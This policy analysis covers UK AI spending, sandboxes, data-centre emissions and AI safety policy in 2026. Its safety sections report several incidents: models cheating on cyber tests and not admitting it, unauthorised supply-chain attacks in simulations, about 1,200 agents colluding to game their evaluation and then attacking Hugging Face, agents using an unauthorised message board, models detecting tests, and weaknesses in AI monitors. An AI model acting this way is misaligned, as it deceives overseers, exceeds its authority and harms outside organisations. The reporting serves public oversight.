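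John Healey's Budget on 28 October contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The details HM Treasury published four days earlier suggest security was the priority. Biosecurity, AISI and two cyber defence projects received £415 million between them, while the Sovereign AI Fund received an extra £60 million.

The two cyber projects are a £60 million "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend networks and a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both could also provide work for British companies, so security and growth spending are not clearly separate.

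The government's biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Amazon is giving British chip designers up to £25 million in cloud credits. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, and recipients tend to get used to the products. A laboratory that builds its methods around an American model will find it harder to switch to a British one later.

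Healey also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. The AI Economics Institute is the obvious body for this work. In August he had said the institute would open to cooperation with other G7 countries (HM Treasury).

### Small sums, large companies

These amounts are tiny compared with what the biggest technology companies spend. If Lord Dixon's figure of £500 billion a year for the leading companies is roughly right, they spend £700 million about every 12 hours.

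Britain can't close a gap like that, and ministers are not trying to. A fairer test is whether the money is large enough to matter to the companies that receive it, and that varies by company. OLIX raised $220 million from investors earlier in 2026, more than the December contracts are worth to all three chip companies together. A respected first customer may be more useful to OLIX than the cash, while a smaller firm like Doubleword probably needs both.

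### "Reindustrialise with AI" and "good growth in every postcode"

"Reindustrialise with AI" has mostly meant government purchases of chips, investment in the companies that design them, and training for engineers. Ministers also count measures with little connection to AI. In the same few days as the chip contracts, they announced £140 million for eleven quantum computing companies and £35 million for young entrepreneurs.

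The companies mainly design chips and do very little manufacturing themselves. The hardware plan expressly ruled out copying every part of the global supply chain, but it promised them access to a network of manufacturers. Chip design can create well-paid jobs, but 450 are too few to replace those at a steelworks.

"Good growth in every postcode" is a broader slogan. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), ministers say they will achieve it by "putting places in control of their economic future" and supporting people who start businesses. The first part is Burnham's devolution policy, which would exist without AI. For AI, the Budget package offered chip design facilities in Edinburgh and a talent development centre in Manchester. Like the Durham computer, these are well away from London but in cities with strong universities. The schools programme comes closer to the slogan because it is meant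 to reach every nation and region.

This policy hardly differs from Starmer's on sovereignty. Starmer announced a strategy for British-controlled computing on the day the hardware plan came out (Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026)). Kendall had already defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies" while welcoming foreign technology and investment, in a speech that Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reprinted. Narayan's statement in October that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas" is consistent with her speech.

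Despite the reported unease in Burnham's team about a US-centred approach, ministers kept the AI Growth Zones and accepted the American credits. They have also put more public money into British companies.

The differences are clearer in how ministers justify the spending. Starmer's government talked mainly about growth and winning a race. Healey promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind", and the Budget put some money into research on what might happen to them. He has not yet said what the government would do if the research showed large job losses.

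### Advice from the government's own scientists

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, thought the existing policy lacked a plan. It wrote to Narayan in July, and the letter became public on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) describes the council's aim as a country that can make its own strategic choices about AI. The council warned that without urgent action, Britain could end up as "a high-value AI customer".

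It made four recommendations, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. The government should:

- map the country's AI infrastructure
- put a single official in charge of coordinating investment decisions
- strengthen skills, research and access to data
- test British models in public services, including health and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones

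Ministers could use the map to decide where dependence is acceptable. For example, they might accept an American model for summarising meeting notes but want a British one for analysing intelligence, in which case replacing the note-summarising model would waste money.

The council also suggested reserving supercomputer time for the trials and considering an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Narayan had already ruled out spending large sums on a rival to the American language models, but a smaller model for specific public services might still be consistent with that decision.

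The government does not appear to have published a reply, but its actions address part of the letter. The Budget put money into skills and British companies, and the procurement scheme lets public services try British products. However, the government has not named a single coordinating official, and the job would be harder now than when the council wrote because investment decisions are spread across BIST, the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the British Business Bank. Most of the money is in a department that doesn't employ Ollie Ilott, who runs the AI Taskforce and might otherwise seem the natural choice.

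On the day of the Budget, UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, similarly called the government's approach to sovereignty too fragmented and asked for a unified plan (Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). UKAI's members could gain from more public spending. The council's agreement on this point carries more weight because it has less of an interest in the outcome.

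### Relaxing the rules

Starmer's government also wanted to let companies try out AI where existing regulations prevent it. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the laws the government planned to pass.

The Bill would create "sandboxes", controlled trials in which a business could use a new technology with real customers under relaxed rules. If a trial went well, the government could remove some of the requirements permanently, according to Pinsent Masons' *King’s Speech*. The powers would apply across the economy. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* lists medicines, autonomous ships and defence technology as well as AI. The AI Growth Lab, which ministers were already planning in March, would be the sandbox for AI.

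Suppose the rules require a qualified engineer to inspect every railway bridge in person, and a company thinks a drone with AI can find cracks more cheaply. In a sandbox, the regulator could let the company use the drone on 40 bridges for a year, while engineers rechecked some of them. If the drone missed no more cracks than the engineers did, ministers could drop the requirement everywhere.

The last step is the risky one because forty bridges may not include the unusual design on which the drone fails, and dangerous cracks are so rare that there might be none during a year's trial. Permanent repeal needs much more evidence than temporary permission for a trial.

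In the House of Lords on 26 March, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety duties would be among the rules that a sandbox could never change. Baroness Lloyd replied that there would "indeed be safeguards" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The strength of those safeguards will depend on the Bill's wording, especially whether Parliament lists the protected rules or leaves the choice to ministers.

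Two other parts of the Bill could matter as much as the sandboxes. Departments would gain powers to revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*). Ministers could also direct how regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive pursue economic growth, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*. An official judging whether an AI-controlled crane was safe would then work for a body with a legal duty to promote growth. Supporters would say that regulators have tended to ignore the harm caused by delay.

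In May the government expected to introduce the Bill within months. It is unclear whether it had done so by early December. It is also unclear who is in charge of the AI Growth Lab. Narayan's list of duties doesn't include the lab, although "AI policy" could cover it.

### Electricity and emissions

Data centres need a lot of electricity, which is expensive in Britain. In the Budget the Treasury blamed the conflict in the Middle East for higher bills and admitted that the grid had "not kept pace with demand". In November 2025 the government announced electricity discounts for data centres in AI Growth Zones in Scotland, Cumbria and the North East, which should make the price less of an obstacle there.

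The government had also badly underestimated emissions from AI computing. In July 2025 DSIT forecast that it would produce at most 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. In April 2026 the department published a correction, which Computer Weekly quotes, raising the estimate to 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected total.

Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, reports that the change alarmed MPs and campaigners. The new figure of 123 million tonnes covers ten years, an average of 12.3 million a year, which is about 87 times the old figure. Dividing the ten-year total by the old figure gives nearly 900, which is misleading because the two cover different periods.

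The first forecast was implausibly low. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* assumed 11.2 gigawatts of data centres, which would use about 98 billion kilowatt-hours a year if they ran constantly. To emit only 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, they would need electricity that produced about 1.5 grams per kilowatt-hour. The government's 2030 target for the whole grid is 50 grams.

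Carbon Brief estimated that the data centres would emit about 2 million tonnes a year if gas supplied just 5% of their power, and far more if they relied on it heavily. Data Centre Review's *The Government got data centre emissions wrong* accepts that the official figures were too low, but objects that Carbon Brief's highest figures describe a scenario, not a likely outcome. The objection is fair, since their gas use will depend on how quickly the grid can connect them to cleaner power. Developers facing a wait of several years have a reason to install gas generators.

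Burnham's energy policy makes this harder to predict. In the Budget, ministers said they had made good progress on clean power and that "the focus now is to unleash cheap electricity". Wind and solar farms may be the cheapest way to do that. If they aren't, the government will have to choose between lower bills for industry and lower emissions from the data centres it is helping to build.

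## AI safety policy from July to December 2026

On 22 July, two days after Burnham closed DSIT, AISI was in the news for part of its ordinary work, testing whether five of the most advanced AI models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five did, and that most did not admit it when asked. Testers need to know this because a model that succeeds by cheating can look more capable than it is.

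### AISI after the move

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept testing new models through the autumn. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, describes a test of an OpenAI model before its public release. AI models had previously attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, although they had been told only to complete the test. AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same.

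The testers used AI to simulate the whole exercise, including the outside systems, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't harm anyone. They also switched off the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as a software package.

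The result suggests that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was more prone to go beyond its instructions, which makes its filters more important. It doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use, with the filters on. AISI cited four reports of real incidents as background to the test, including one of its own.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a harder test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built a copy of a company's computer network, called Zero Energy, for models to attack. Practice networks often contain a deliberate weakness for the attacker to find, but this one had none, and its design had gone through a security review. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke in, again with their safeguards off.

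In July, Ian Hogarth and Lord Tarassenko both feared that the reorganisation would set AISI back about a year. Its published tests show little sign of that. The September test was partly a response to incidents in July and August, so AISI probably did most of the work on it after leaving DSIT.

The institute's access to new models, which Narayan called "very tenuous" in July, now looks even less secure. The *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just said there was a more than 10% chance of AI threatening human extinction within ten years.

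If the report was right, Anthropic did not break any British law. AISI depends on a separate arrangement with each developer for early access to models, so it can have access to OpenAI's newest model but not to Anthropic's.

Official documents place AISI in either the Cabinet Office or the OPMC, and officials use the two names loosely. This makes little practical difference, since AISI answers to Narayan and Louise Haigh either way.

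### The case for a law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Starmer left office without passing such a law. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged Starmer's successor to keep the promise. He conceded that the case for such a law in 2024 had relied heavily on abilities that AI might one day have. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the chancellor had warned banks to prepare for a major incident.

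Ritchie wants rules for the companies that develop AI models, regardless of how customers use those models. When he gave evidence in February, Narayan favoured regulating particular harms. His approach works reasonably well for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, because equality and data protection law already apply to the bank. It does much less about a developer that lets thousands of copies of an unreleased model work with little supervision.

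This problem became real in July, in an incident at OpenAI. According to the German article *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), about 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to keep apart worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September about an incident in which AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, and how confident ministers were in the tests that developers run before releasing a model.

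Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September, but Narayan does not appear to have published one.

Ministers had some reasons to hesitate over legislation. American companies would be difficult to bind, and a developer that resented a British law might give AISI less help. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as carefully balancing its access to developers against the growing calls for regulation. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate at least one leading developer fairly directly. The risk of losing access is also a weaker argument against a law if companies are already withholding models without one.

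### Narayan's October speech

Narayan spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October, after several weeks of what he called "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees. He wanted to show that the government took these predictions seriously. He said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that he wanted machines that left human beings in charge.

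Narayan began with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws, and he later praised AISI as one such institution.

The comparison is a good one, but it also exposes a weakness in his policy. Britain already had factory laws in the 1820s, before it had inspectors, so the inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills. AISI had no such law behind it in 2026. It could test a model only if the developer agreed, and it couldn't order the developer to change it.

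Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to use every power the government had. In July he had told MPs only that he was "not at all ruling out" a legal footing for AISI. The new wording sounded firmer, but it left ministers to decide what was necessary.

He was more definite about international standards, which he expected AISI to play a significant role in shaping. He said the government would publish its initial priorities for them that afternoon. He thought Britain could not protect itself alone, because developers were releasing increasingly capable models that anyone could download.

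He also admitted that the government couldn't stop the changes AI brings, but promised never to leave working people to bear the burden of them.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

Seven weeks later, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter. They were mainly concerned with companies using AI to build their next models.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains the process. At AI companies, AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can produce even more capable AI. If the process no longer needed people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

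ai-monitor gives the main figures from the letter:

- Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day the researcher works. At the start of 2026 it was half a day.
- OpenAI's agents finish almost half of research tasks that last several hours without human help.
- AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
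- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are self-reported and mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much progress it makes. A researcher could have agents run fifty experiments in a day and learn nothing from 49 of them. METR's estimate is more relevant because it is about the pace of improvement, but METR also had to rely on the companies' internal data.

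De Zoete and Burnikell also warned Burnham that human supervision was falling behind. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flagged around 100,000 records of their work as possible problems, and people looked at about 50 of them.

AISI's tests gave reasons for caution about using AI to check the rest. When GPT-6.2 Astra looked for misconduct by another model, it missed 19% of the known cases. When the testers also showed it the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, a surprising result because more information should help. One possible explanation is that a plausible justification for an action can mislead an AI checker, much as it can mislead a person.

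In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also detected that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to hide this. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use, so AISI's results become less useful as models get better at detecting tests.

The letter also covered cyberattacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. A model that can complete a one-hour task today would be able to complete an eight-hour task in two years if the length doubled every eight months, and a task of about 28 hours if it doubled every five.

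According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, De Zoete and Burnikell's main conclusion was that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be good enough for much more capable systems. They warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it had begun.

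Some coverage made the letter sound more certain than it was. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes to the letter a remark that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham made this comment himself, between two quotations from the letter.

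### Burnham's statement to MPs

Burnham received the letter on Sunday 29 November and quoted it to the Liaison Committee the next day. He was already preparing to say something about AI. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. He told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand. AISI may well have written the letter to support his announcement, but that would not weaken the evidence in it.

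A cyberattack had made the subject more urgent by forcing the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline the week before. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not finished their work. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the rise could be due to victims getting better at recognising AI's role.

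He proposed four principles for an international agreement. The table compares them with the position in Britain when he spoke.

| Principle | What Burnham wants | In Britain at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | AISI tests for problems, but ministers can't stop a release |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Mostly voluntary for AI developers |
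| Independent checks | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories | AISI tests models if developers agree |
| AI for good | Developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them | Mostly up to the developers |

The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of major economies, in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. The standards are the next step in the work Narayan announced in October. Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

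Burnham also made several commitments at home:

- a new cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair
- a rapid review of every department's cyber defences
- an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, promising a review of whether its rules should cover government services
- publication of the delayed National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December

Critics complained that the Bill leaves out most of the public sector. The amendment is a modest concession to them because it contains only a promise to consider changing this.

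None of these measures would put a legal duty on AI developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. That evening he sent the MPs a two-page letter following up on the hearing, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

### Can an international agreement keep up?

The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, so an agreement there could achieve more than a British law. It would also be much harder to reach, because G20 governments normally agree their statements by consensus and any one of them can try to weaken the text.

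The timetable is also a problem, because Britain will not host the leaders' summit until November 2027. If AI's cyber abilities keep doubling every five months, models will by then be able to complete cyber tasks about five times as long. The Straits Times reports that Burnham accepted the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. In May Jade Leung, then the prime minister's AI adviser, told an interviewer that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

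Burnham could build on earlier international efforts. Several heads of state had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September. Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urging governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. No. 10's announcement mentions neither call and gives no indication that Britain signed either. Britain has signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI but, as of February, had no date for ratifying it.

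Britain's most useful contribution may be AISI. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, many of which have no comparable body. That is a lot to ask of a small institute that must also test new models, write standards and advise the prime minister. The extra money in the Budget should help, but few people can do this work and AI companies pay them well.

### Reactions

Liam Byrne told Burnham that the four principles were "really good to hear". His Business and Trade Committee had recommended many of the same things in a report on AI safety two weeks earlier. He was less confident that the companies would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

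Byrne's example shows that Burnham's second and third principles would have to settle who decides how much of an evaluator's report the public can read. Redaction can be legitimate, because a report might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But if the developer decides what to redact, independent checks reassure only the people who see the full version.

Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. "Even they are becoming worried," he said. This is encouraging for an agreement, but a company that sincerely wants rules for the whole industry may still resist disclosing its own research while its rivals keep theirs secret.

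ai-monitor praised the letter's sober tone but thought it revealed a flaw in existing regulation, which mostly applies when a company puts a product on the market. Developers now use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside can test them. On this view, a law that required AISI to test every model before release would still come too late. Suppose a developer finished a model in January, used it to design a successor and released the first model in June. AISI's test in May might find a serious flaw, but by then the flawed model would have done four months of work on the next one.

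This is a strong argument for covering internal use in any future law. It also applies to the current voluntary arrangements, which give AISI access to models that are nearly ready for release.

Others wanted the government to go much further. A PoliticsHome opinion piece, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, argued that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems can't reliably control them. Burnham didn't propose a ban or a pause. He told MPs he didn't want to create "a sense that all is doom", and spoke about how AI could help health research and productivity. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) expected 2027 to be a very important year for AI regulation.

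### Who took the lead

Narayan gave the main speech on AI safety in October, but by the end of November Burnham had taken over the subject. AISI's directors wrote to him directly, his office published their letter, and he announced the policy himself. It was the most important AI announcement since July. No. 10's announcement doesn't mention Narayan, Patrick Vallance or the AI Taskforce, though they may have done much of the preparation.

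Burnham spoke to two heads of AI companies on Saturday, received AISI's letter on Sunday and published it on Monday afternoon. AISI was now in the same part of government as his office, which probably helped him move quickly.

But a prime minister could already do this under the old arrangements. In 2023 Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis together at No. 10 and announced the institute that November. Starmer had AISI's chief technology officer as his personal adviser on AI while the institute was still in DSIT. Burnham's interest in AI, which grew considerably during the autumn, probably explains more of the speed than AISI's move out of DSIT does.

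The response to the DWP attack is a better test of how the departments now work together. DCMS had taken over government cybersecurity in July, but Burnham asked Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, to commission the review of every department's defences. That makes sense, because permanent secretaries answer to her, not to Lisa Nandy. It also means the Cabinet Office is again directing work it formally gave up in 2025, while most of the specialists are in DCMS.

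The new cabinet committee could help with this kind of overlap. It has a narrower subject and a more powerful chair than the digital and technology committee that Burnham abolished. No. 10 did not name the new committee's other members, so it is unclear whether Nandy will be one of them.
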